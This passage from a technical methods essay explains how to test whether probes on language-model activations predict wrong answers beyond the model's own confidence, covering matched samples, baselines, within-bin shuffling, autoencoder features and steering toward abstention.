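The wording may also not have caused all the errors. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, it has about an even chance of answering correctly six times in a row, and it could then fail on the seventh attempt with no change of wording. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. A simple control would be to ask the known questions again with a plain prompt and one worked example, and count the errors.

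Chance can't explain everything, though. The confident errors under different prompts overlapped much more than equally large random samples of errors did. For Llama on TriviaQA in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the overlap was 27% for confident errors and 4% for the random samples. (Overlap here is the number of errors that two prompts share, divided by the number that occur under either.)

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the models knew the answers to the questions classed as known. They used steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to shift the activations from those typical of wrong answers toward those typical of right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on the known TriviaQA questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the models had failed all six times. The difference supports the sorting as a whole, but since most errors on known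 questions stayed wrong, it can't confirm that a model knows any particular fact.

Scoring mistakes are a bigger problem among confident errors than among errors in general. Both studies marked an answer wrong unless it exactly matched the reference answer. *HACK* reports an inspection of 40 supposed errors, one of which was essentially right. If a model is confident in a fifth of its errors, and these include all the wrongly marked answers, the rate of scoring mistakes rises from 1 in 40 overall to 1 in 8 among the confident errors. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues removed synonyms, near matches and other doubtful cases, which discarded between 10% and 45% of the errors.

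### When the probe reads the prompt

A model's activations reflect the wording of its prompt, so a difference in activations between two matched conditions is, by itself, weak evidence of a difference in confidence. Even a probe trained on other material might respond to a word such as "guess" in one of the prompts, or to the prompt's length or tone. Its output would then change between the conditions for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence.

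Experimenters can address this by repeating the comparison with several manipulations that have little in common, much as Morales and colleagues recommend combining human experiments whose confounds don't overlap. One pair of prompts could use extra statements, another a more credible source and a third the model's own earlier answer. It helps if the same surface change raises confidence in one manipulation and lowers it in another. In Kim and colleagues' results, adding the original text raised stated confidence and adding irrelevant text lowered it, so a probe that responded only to length could not track confidence in both cases.

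Twenty paraphrases of one manipulation can't replace several different manipulations, because the paraphrases can all share the same confound. Using more questions doesn't help either. If each manipulation's wording pushed a probe's score up or down at random, an experiment with four manipulations would have a 1 in 16 chance of the score moving in the same direction as confidence in all of them. With six manipulations, the chance would be 1 in 64. Simhi and colleagues' probes for errors on questions whose answers the model knows worked almost as well on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not match confidence for that test.

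The reverse design has a neater solution. Two prompts often cause errors on different questions, so an experimenter can look for pairs like this, in which all four answers have similar confidence:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong |

Each prompt and each question now appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A probe that responds only to the prompt, only to the question, or to the sum of the two gives right and wrong answers the same average score.

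Finding such pairs takes many questions. In *HACK*, the overlap between the errors under two kinds of prompt ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. At an overlap of 0.4, two prompts that each cause 100 errors share 57 of them, so each prompt has 43 errors that don't occur under the other. If a fifth of those are confident, getting 50 usable errors per prompt would require about 580 errors under each. At an error rate of 5%, that would take almost 12,000 known questions. Simhi and colleagues got between 15,000 and 16,100 from TriviaQA for each model.

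## Training and testing a probe on matched answers

Once a researcher has matched answers or matched prompts, training and testing a probe takes five steps:

1. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set.
2. Match right and wrong answers on confidence in the training set, the test set or both.
3. Fit the probe on the training questions.
4. On the test questions, compare the probe with the model's confidence alone, and with the two combined.
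5. Apply the same probe to a manipulation that played no part in its training.

### Splitting the questions

If the model answered each question several times, all its answers to a question should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognizing a question from training and repeating its label. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, this mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item had produced several examples, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) showed four small models 500 medical exam questions, each once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They avoided the mistake by keeping both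 versions of a question in the same set.

Researchers often compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The bootstrap should draw whole questions, with all their answers, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

### Which set to match

Suppose a model's activations contain two independent features, one for confidence and one for error, each with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. Across all answers, right and wrong answers differ on average by 1.5 on the confidence feature and 0.5 on the error feature. In the matched set, they have the same distribution of confidence and differ only on the error feature.

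| | AUROC on all answers | AUROC on matched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence feature alone | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on all answers | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Probe trained on matched answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Matching only the test set tests whether an ordinary probe detects anything besides confidence, but this test can miss a signal that is there. The ordinary probe gives the confidence feature three times the weight of the error feature. On matched answers, the confidence feature contributes only noise, so the probe scores 0.54 when 0.64 is possible. Comparing answers within narrow bins of measured confidence removes most of this noise if the confidence feature closely follows measured confidence.

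Matching confidence in only the training set keeps the probe from using it as a shortcut while it learns. Testing on unmatched answers then measures how useful the probe would be on ordinary answers. But what the probe learned may still correlate with confidence in the unmatched test set, so a good score there doesn't rule out confidence as the explanation.

Matching both the training and test sets is the most direct test of whether the activations contain information about correctness at equal confidence. It also requires the most data, because confident errors are scarce and both sets need them. Cross-validation makes better use of the available errors. The researcher divides the questions into five groups, for example, trains the probe on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on its question.

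### Fitting the probe

A logistic regression like the one Yuan and colleagues used is usually enough. When Mishra and colleagues replaced their logistic regression with a small neural network, AUROC rose by only 0.037 on average.

The researcher also has to choose a layer, and should do so without using the test answers. Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer and reported its AUROC on the same answers. If 20 layers contained no signal and their scores were independent, the highest AUROC would still average about 0.61 on a test with 25 wrong answers and 225 right ones. Neighboring layers usually give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller.

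Which tokens the probe reads also matters. In the first test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. On one set of logic questions, 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer. On math problems, the text stopped at the first appearance of the correct number, so its length depended on the label. A later test avoided both problems by giving the probe only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluding answers that had already reached a conclusion by then.

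### The confidence-only baseline

A confidence-only baseline is a predictor given nothing but the model's confidence. The researcher fits it on the same training questions as the probe, ideally with every available measure of confidence, and then adds the probe's score to see whether prediction improves:

log odds of being right = a + b × confidence

log odds of being right = a + b × confidence + g × probe score

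The scores used to fit the second regression should also come from cross-validation. A probe's scores on its own training answers are misleadingly good, so the regression would rely on them too heavily.

A probe may beat this baseline only because it measures confidence more accurately. It can also add information despite scoring below the baseline. In the example above, the probe trained on matched answers scores 0.64 and confidence scores 0.86, but the two together reach 0.87. That gain is only 0.01, although the probe also scores 0.64 when confidence is equal. A probe that adds little across all answers can therefore still have a moderate signal among matched ones.

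A probe looks better when compared with a weak baseline. Mishra and colleagues' probe scored 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than agreement among samples, depending on the model. Its lead over P(True) was 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models and almost zero on the two larger ones. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a probe scored 0.11 higher than a classifier that counted words in the text, but only slightly higher than fitted entropy. The paper recommends comparing probes with a fitted measure by default.

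A probe's contribution can also be exaggerated if the baseline it is added to is poorly fitted. In the same study, adding activations to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. But entropy alone scored 0.727, higher than the combination without activations, so part of the gain may reflect how poorly that combination was fitted.

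The opposite mistake can nearly remove the baseline features from the combined probe. Researchers often shrink the activations with principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of correlated numbers with a few combinations of them. Early versions of the looped-model study applied this step to 24,576 activation values and a handful of confidence and length features together. The features kept almost no weight, and the combined probe scored the same as a probe on activations alone. Compressing only the activations and adding the other features afterward fixed the problem.

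A probe can be compared with a baseline that includes more than confidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used a baseline built from the written solutions. The baseline's AUROC was 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the probe's was 0.81 for both. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the margin the researchers had set. Adding the probe's score to the baseline still raised AUROC.

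For arithmetic, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, put five predictors into one regression. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words. Two predictors were probes, two were measures of confidence, and the fifth, called circuit loading, measured how much the model relied on the units that it uses for sums written in digits. These are the shares of the variance in correctness that the regression attributed to two of them:

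| | Circuit loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Circuit loading explained confidence at least as well as either probe did, and it was statistically significant in all three languages with the other predictors included. It therefore helped explain confidence even in Spanish, where entropy explained almost four times as much.

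### Shuffling within confidence bins

Researchers often shuffle data and repeat the analysis to test whether a probe's score could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels before training and got an average AUROC of 0.488, which shows that their procedure doesn't produce high scores from noise. But a probe that reads only confidence would pass the same test, because shuffled labels are unrelated to confidence too.

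Shuffling the activations, or the probe's scores, across all answers has the same flaw. It breaks their link with correctness and also their link with confidence. To test for information beyond confidence, the researcher should shuffle only among answers in the same narrow confidence bin:

1. Compute the probe's AUROC on the test answers.
2. Within each bin, reassign the probe's scores to the answers at random, leaving confidence and correctness in place.
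3. Recompute the AUROC, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

For the calibrated model in the first section, a probe that detected only the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. Shuffling the probe's scores across all 200 answers gives a mean AUROC of about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the probe looks highly significant. Shuffling within each of the two confidence levels always gives 0.70, and therefore a p-value of 1, because all answers at the same level have the same score.

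If the bins are too wide, differences in confidence within a bin can still affect the probe's results. If the researcher used the test answers to choose the layer, they have to repeat that choice for each shuffle.

### A probe that beat shuffled data but not confidence

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison on image classifiers. Each layer of these networks mixes the outputs of earlier layers, with weights that depend on the image. The entropy of the weights is high when they are spread evenly, which could mean that the network is unsure. Liang and colleagues tested whether this routing entropy predicts errors once confidence is known.

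They trained 24 networks, covering two architectures, two image datasets, two kinds of routing and three random seeds, and tested each on 10,000 images. For the within-bin test, they sorted the images into 15 confidence bins and, in each bin, compared accuracy between the third of images with the lowest routing entropy and the third with the highest. They used the largest accuracy gap in any bin as the statistic for a permutation test, shuffling routing entropy within bins 5,000 times.

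One network had a gap of 34.5 percentage points and a p value of 0.038. Two others that differed from it only in the random seed had p values of 0.48 and 0.70. There were 30 tests in total, counting those on six more networks, so one or two p values below 0.05 would be unsurprising. No p value was below 0.0017, the threshold corrected for the number of tests.

Next, they trained predictors to estimate correctness from confidence and the routing entropy of every layer. One control replaced the routing entropies with those of another image, drawn from the whole dataset, and another replaced them with zeros, leaving only confidence. They compared the predictors by log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Log loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

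| Real routing entropies compared with | Difference in log loss, in thousandths of a nat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled routing entropies | −0.30 | −0.54 to −0.10 |
| Confidence only | +1.28 | +0.45 to +2.36 |

The predictor did better with real routing entropies than with shuffled ones, but it did best with no routing entropies at all. Shuffling the entropies across all the images also destroyed their correlation with confidence, so a researcher who compared only real and shuffled entropies would wrongly conclude that routing entropy helps to predict errors.

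The second comparison doesn't prove that routing entropy contains nothing new. Extra inputs make a predictor harder to fit, so the improvement from adding them is

improvement = information beyond confidence − extra fitting error

If the information improves prediction by 2 thousandths of a nat and the extra fitting error worsens it by 3, the predictor gets worse by 1. Liang and colleagues also tried a baseline that used all the logits instead of just the top probability. Adding routing entropy again made prediction slightly worse, but the interval (−0.05 to +2.46) included zero.

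They ran simulations to find out how much information their method could miss. They drew confidence values and routing entropies from the real data, then generated artificial correctness labels that depended on routing entropy by a known amount. When the effect was 0.01 nats, the predictor recovered 59%, 52%, 33% and 24% of it in four settings. When the effect was 0.005 nats, the predictor recovered 32%, 26% and 6% in three settings and did worse than confidence alone in the fourth.

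An effect of 0.01 nats corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 among equally confident answers of which 90% are right, assuming normally distributed scores. Fitting the probe could therefore remove much of the gain from a real signal of that strength. With an effect of that size, the within-bin test passed the strict threshold in 85% of simulated datasets in one setting but only 18.5% in another.

The result also depended on the analysis procedure. An earlier version scaled the inputs using all the images, including the test images, and had several other flaws. In that version, routing entropy appeared to reduce log loss by 20 thousandths of a nat, though the interval included zero. On the same 23 networks, the corrected procedure showed an increase of 1.3 thousandths of a nat.

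The method also applies to language models, although their internal signals may add a different amount to confidence than those of small image classifiers. A researcher can pick a direction in the language model's activations, generate artificial labels that depend on confidence and slightly on that direction, and run the whole analysis on them. If the analysis recovers little of that direction's effect, a failure to beat confidence with the real labels is weak evidence that the activations contain nothing beyond confidence.

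### Probes and confidence in code models

Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps. Miglani and colleagues wanted to know if activations in diffusion models predict whether a program will pass its tests, and if they do so better than confidence does.

They compared attempts at the same programming problem, so they could use only problems where some of a model's attempts passed and others failed. DiffuCoder-7B made five attempts at each of 120 problems, and 19 problems qualified. Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, made eight attempts at each of 180 problems, and 56 qualified.

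| | Attempts | Probe | Confidence measure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 95 | 0.842 | Token entropy | 0.838 |
| DiffuCoder | 95 | 0.842 | Probability of the program with its tokens masked | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 448 | 0.677 | Probability of the completed text | 0.703 |

DiffuCoder's probe outperformed one measure of confidence by 0.044 and the other by only 0.004. The second comparison is fairer because that measure is stronger, and choosing the best layer had already given the probe an advantage. There are no usable confidence intervals because the bootstrap drew problems with repeats but then counted each repeated problem only once, so Miglani and colleagues make no claims about significance.

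These comparisons give no good reason to prefer a probe to confidence, but they don't show that the two contain the same information. To find out, the researchers would need to combine the probe with confidence.

One of their controls shows that the probe detects more than broad differences in coding style. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. The probe scored 0.670 on 392 altered programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. However, a small bug could also lower the model's confidence, and the probe might be detecting that.

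### Comparing questions and comparing answers

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combines activations with a baseline and also compares answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. It had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning.

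| Test answers | Baseline | Baseline's AUROC | With activations | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 (45 wrong) | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 735 (59 wrong) | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| The same 735 | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The question features included the length of the prompt, the number of proof steps and which option was correct. Adding them to the baseline cut the gain to about a third of its earlier size, though the last row also uses the corrected method for combining activations with other features. Whether the remaining gain is reliable depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the questions for cross-validation. The researcher tried 31 divisions, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

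Two answers to the same question are matched on difficulty, and the probe still ranked 74% of these pairs correctly (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline was close to chance on these pairs, so its measures of confidence can't explain the probe's success, although a better measure might. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so much of what the probe picked up was available in the text.

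The result did not clearly extend to other cases. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (45% to 61%). On another version of the model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (46% to 67%).

The study also includes a rough confidence-matched comparison. It covers 1,855 answers to logic questions for which all the model's other usable answers agreed. The probe separated the 36 wrong answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77). The model answered each question only four times, so agreement is a coarse control for confidence. The comparison also mixes questions, so differences in their difficulty could explain some of the 0.69.

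### An example with 25 confident errors

Suppose a confidence bin contains 25 wrong answers and 225 right ones, and the probe's AUROC in that bin is 0.60. A standard formula for the standard error (SE) is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of right ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both get a higher error score than a random right one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random wrong answer gets a higher error score than two random right ones.

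Here Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45, so the standard error is 0.063 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.72. The probe could be at chance, or as good as the one Wang tested on Llama's unanimous answers, which scored 0.70. Even if the true AUROC is 0.60, the interval would exclude chance in only about 38% of experiments of this size.

Increasing the number of right answers from 225 to 2,250 would reduce the standard error only from 0.063 to 0.060. To exclude chance 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 75 wrong answers and 675 right ones. Averaging across bins also improves precision. If four bins each had 25 wrong answers and the same AUROC, the interval for their average would be about 0.54 to 0.66.

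The difference between the probe's AUROC and a baseline's is also uncertain. Suppose the two AUROCs have the same standard error in the original bin and a correlation of 0.8 because they come from the same answers. The interval on the difference is then about ±0.08, so a lead of 0.05 would be inconclusive.

Setting a minimum number of errors in advance keeps a researcher from reading too much into a tiny sample. The looped-model study required at least 30 errors in the test set. Its first fixed-length test on GSM8K had only 21, so the researcher ran a larger one with 85 errors. Even 30 errors give an imprecise estimate. If 90% of the answers were right, the interval around an AUROC of 0.60 would be about ±0.11.

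### Testing on a new manipulation

In the last step, the researcher keeps the probe's weights and layer fixed and tests it on answers produced in a different way. For example, the training answers might come from prompts that cite more or less credible sources, and the test answers from prompts that show or hide the model's own earlier answer. The researcher again matches right and wrong answers on confidence in the new set. A probe that learned some quirk of the first prompts should then do worse.

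Mishra and colleagues show how much the type of change can matter. Their probes, trained on textbook-style questions, averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions in the same style.

| Change at test | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| The same questions as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
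| Questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 for the four models. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the format of the training set barely changed AUROC (0.561 before and 0.559 after), so format doesn't explain the drop. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way the exam's wrong options were written caused it, but they didn't test this directly. If they had run only the first two tests, the probe would have looked much more general than it was.

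A probe that passes a transfer test may still be tracking confidence, because confidence can also predict correctness under new conditions. In the same study, P(True)'s performance dropped by 0.06 when the questions changed style, less than the probe's did. The confidence-only baseline therefore has to go through the transfer test too, with its coefficients held fixed like the probe's weights.

Performance-matched prompts raise another problem. The researcher compares the probe's average score between two conditions instead of ranking answers within one, and a change of style can shift all the scores together. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best cutoff between right and wrong ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles. A useful control is a pair of prompts that differ in wording but produce the same accuracy and confidence. The difference in their probe scores gives an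 idea of how much wording alone can change the scores.

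## Two studies that matched answers and then tested internal features

A probe can find information in a model's activations, but researchers have to change the activations to test whether the model uses it. Patel and colleagues looked for individual features that differed between their four groups of answers, then removed some of those features while the model answered questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared activations for confident and uncertain correct answers and used the difference to steer a model toward or away from abstaining.

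### Splitting activations into features

A single activation value usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero:

z = σ(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂z + b₁

Here x is the original list, z is the longer one, and x̂ is x reconstructed from z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ stays close to x while most entries of z stay at zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

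Patel and colleagues used published autoencoders for two models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder at each of the 32 layers turns 4,096 activation values into 32,768 features. For Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder at each of the 42 layers turns 3,584 values into 16,384 features.

Whether a feature is active can depend on how a text is worded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether a feature that was active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase. In their largest autoencoder, common features stayed active about 96% of the time, but rare ones only 59% of the time. A rare feature that seems to accompany errors might therefore stop being active when a researcher rewords the questions.

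### Labeling features with two comparisons

Patel and colleagues gave each model about 7,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. They then compared how active each feature was on confident correct answers with how active it was on uncertain correct answers and, separately, on confident wrong answers. Neither comparison included uncertain wrong answers.

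They counted a difference if a rank test gave p < 0.05 and the feature was more active on the uncertain or wrong answers.

| Label | More active on | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Uncertain answers only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | Wrong answers only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | Both | 102 | 934 |

"Pure" means only that the other comparison was not significant. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a pure feature may still reflect a question's difficulty or subject.

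They also acknowledge testing thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 features had nothing to do with correctness, a two-sided test would still find about 250 of them more active on wrong answers. That is close to Llama's 255 pure incorrectness features, so chance could account for many of them.

### How well the groups matched

The paper doesn't give the sizes of the four groups, but we can estimate them for Llama. It answered 61.9% of the questions correctly, and its entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805. If entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread among right and wrong answers, the groups were roughly these sizes:

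| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,600 | 160 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 1,300 |

By this estimate, Llama was right on about 26% of the uncertain questions, where guessing would give 25%. The true figure may be a little higher. Patel and colleagues used a classifier to set aside the 1,632 questions that Llama seemed least likely to get right, and Llama's accuracy on those works out at 32%. Even at 32%, about 70% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses under the threshold model described earlier. Keeping only correct answers therefore leaves performance capacity unmatched, so the first comparison mostly contrasts knowing with guessing.

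The second comparison is less sensitive because its smaller group has far fewer answers than the first comparison's. A feature needs a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations to reach significance in the second comparison, but only 0.10 in the first. A feature that responds equally to uncertainty and error, with a true difference of 0.13 in both comparisons, would be labeled pure uncertainty about 44% of the time, confounded 24% and pure incorrectness 11%. The larger number of uncertainty features is therefore partly a result of the group sizes.

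Confidence also differs between the right and wrong answers in the second comparison. The bin is wide, holding a quarter of all answers, and the wrong answers in it tend to have higher entropy than the right ones. Under the same assumptions, entropy alone would separate the two with an AUROC of about 0.65. A feature that tracked only entropy could pass both tests and be labeled confounded.

Patel and colleagues' check on their cutoffs fits this explanation. When they split the answers at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, which widened both bins, the number of confounded features in Llama grew 4.6-fold. Only 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became confounded. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, so a feature could differ between them because of the questions' subject matter.

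### Removing the features

To suppress a feature, Patel and colleagues set its entry in z to zero, reconstructed the activations with and without that change, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the last token. This leaves unchanged any part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

They first suppressed features one at a time, testing up to five per layer in each category. Suppressing a pure incorrectness feature had almost no effect. Across the 137 they tested in Llama, accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 percentage points and entropy by 0.001. Some pure uncertainty features mattered much more. Suppressing one in a layer near the end of Llama lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points.

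Next, they kept the features whose removal had lowered entropy without hurting accuracy, and suppressed all of those in a category together. For confounded features, they report these results on the other half of the MMLU questions:

| | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama, random features suppressed | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama, 55 confounded features suppressed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
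| Gemma, unchanged | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma, random features suppressed | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma, 39 confounded features suppressed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The random features, which passed the same screening, show that removing a few dozen features doesn't by itself lower entropy. Llama's gain of 1.10 points is probably real, since it would exceed the sampling error even if 10% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. Gemma's gain is only about 14 questions. If just 2% of its answers had switched, the margin of error would be ±0.33 points, and the 95% interval around the gain would include zero.

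Patel and colleagues describe confounded features as harmful to the model's output, but this is true only of the ones they selected. When they chose features by entropy alone, suppressing 86 of them lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.8 points.

The fall in entropy isn't an improvement either. An average entropy of 0.205 means the average probability of the chosen option is at least 85%, a minimum reached only if the model split 30% of its answers evenly between two options and was certain of the rest. Llama was right 63% of the time, so suppressing the features left it overconfident by at least 22 percentage points.

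Llama with and without the 55 features is close to a performance-matched pair. The prompt is the same in both conditions and accuracy differs by about one point, but output confidence is very different. A researcher could check whether an error probe's output stays the same across the two conditions. The probe would need to be trained on the unchanged model, and its score might shift simply because the activations are unusual.

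### Does this separate correctness from uncertainty?

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. Their evidence for features linked to uncertainty is good, since removing those features changes entropy. The evidence for a separate set of correctness features is much weaker. Removing the pure incorrectness features had almost no effect, and classifiers trained on them predicted correctness barely better than chance. We would expect both results if many of these features were false positives.

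Only the confounded features predicted correctness. Three of them from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for entropy. They could be an internal measure of the same confidence, available before the model reaches its output. Adding them to a confidence-only baseline would test this.

A correctness signal could also be spread over many features, in which case suppressing one at a time could easily miss it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions and got AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. Individual autoencoder features explained less than 6% of the variance. When they steered Qwen2-7B along the direction their probe found, its rate of false answers shifted by 9.1 points. But they supplied the answers instead of letting the models write their own, and they did not match the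 right and wrong answers on confidence.

### Steering a model toward answering

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to answer. They used multiple-choice versions of questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

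They built the steering vector from questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly. For each, they calculated a margin:

m = (probability of the best real option) − (probability of abstaining)

They picked 25 of the 75 answers with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, balancing how often the model had chosen each option number. They then computed the vector by subtracting the low group's average activations from the high group's.

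| | Confidence in the answer | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25 high-confidence answers | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 25 low-confidence answers | 0.29 | 0.27 |

All 50 answers were correct, and Kumaran and colleagues say this ensures that the groups differ in confidence and not in performance. But with the abstention option excluded, the model gave its answers an average probability of about 73% in the high-confidence group and 40% in the low-confidence group. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the model is right much more often on questions like the 25 in the high-confidence group than on questions like the 25 in the low-confidence group.

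The groups also differ in how close the model came to abstaining, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, it would change abstention even if it didn't change confidence.

They added the vector, at various strengths and in both directions, while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention was 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The effect grew steadily with strength and reversed when the push was reversed, so general disruption of the model can't explain it. This is strong evidence that activations along this direction influence abstention, but it is less certain what the direction represents.

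### Why lower accuracy among the answered questions is ambiguous

As steering moved from low to high confidence, the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, and accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The two accuracies come from different sets of questions, so the drop doesn't show that Gemma became worse at the task.

Suppose the questions answered at the low-confidence end were all answered at the high-confidence end too. The overall share of correct answers went from 0.335 × 0.592 = 19.8% to 0.93 × 0.537 = 49.9%. The same figures fit three different stories:

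| | Accuracy on the original 33.5% | Accuracy on the added 59.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity fell | 59.2% → 52.0% | 54.7% |
| Capacity stayed the same | 59.2% → 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Capacity rose | 59.2% → 65.0% | 47.3% |

The middle row is plausible, since a model that abstains selectively will abstain more on questions it would get wrong. But the two accuracies give no reason to prefer it to the other rows.

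The researchers could settle this by taking the most probable of the four real options on every question, including those where the model abstained, and calculating accuracy over all 500 at each steering strength. If accuracy stayed the same while confidence in those options changed, steering would provide a performance-matched pair.

### Two routes from steering to abstention

Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. The first was a redistribution of confidence, which they measured as the rise in the probability of the best real option minus the rise in the probability of abstaining, both relative to the same question without steering.

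The other was a change in the decision rule. They fitted two curves, one with steering and one without, relating abstention to the probability of the best real option. The difference between the curves shows how much steering changes the model's chance of abstaining at the same confidence.

For each route, they multiplied the effect of steering on the measure by the effect of the measure on the log odds of abstaining:

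| Route | Effect on log odds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributed confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither (direct effect) | −0.32 | |
| Total | −0.82 | |

The share for redistributed confidence was 71.0% after controlling for question difficulty. The paper explains that the three effects add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82 because effects on log odds aren't strictly additive. The direct effect alone is 39% of the total, so the other two percentages don't mean that only 7% is unexplained.

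A bigger problem is that the first measure, redistributed confidence, is closely tied to the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. Redistributed confidence is the change in the gap between those probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain much of the change in abstention, whatever steering did inside the model.

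The measure would also register a shift if steering only made the model less likely to choose option 5. On average, the best real option started at 0.37 and abstaining at 0.25. Cutting abstention to 0.05 while keeping the real options in the same proportions would raise the best one to about 0.47, which counts as a redistribution of 0.30. Recalculating the probabilities over the four real options alone would show whether steering changed confidence in the answer.

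### What the activations predicted

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded Gemma's activations just before it answered 1,999 questions with no option to abstain. Linear regressions on these activations explained 58% of the variance in output confidence and 39% in stated confidence. The activations explained much of the variance in each measure that the other measure left unexplained. Adding either measure to the activations did not appreciably improve predictions of the other.

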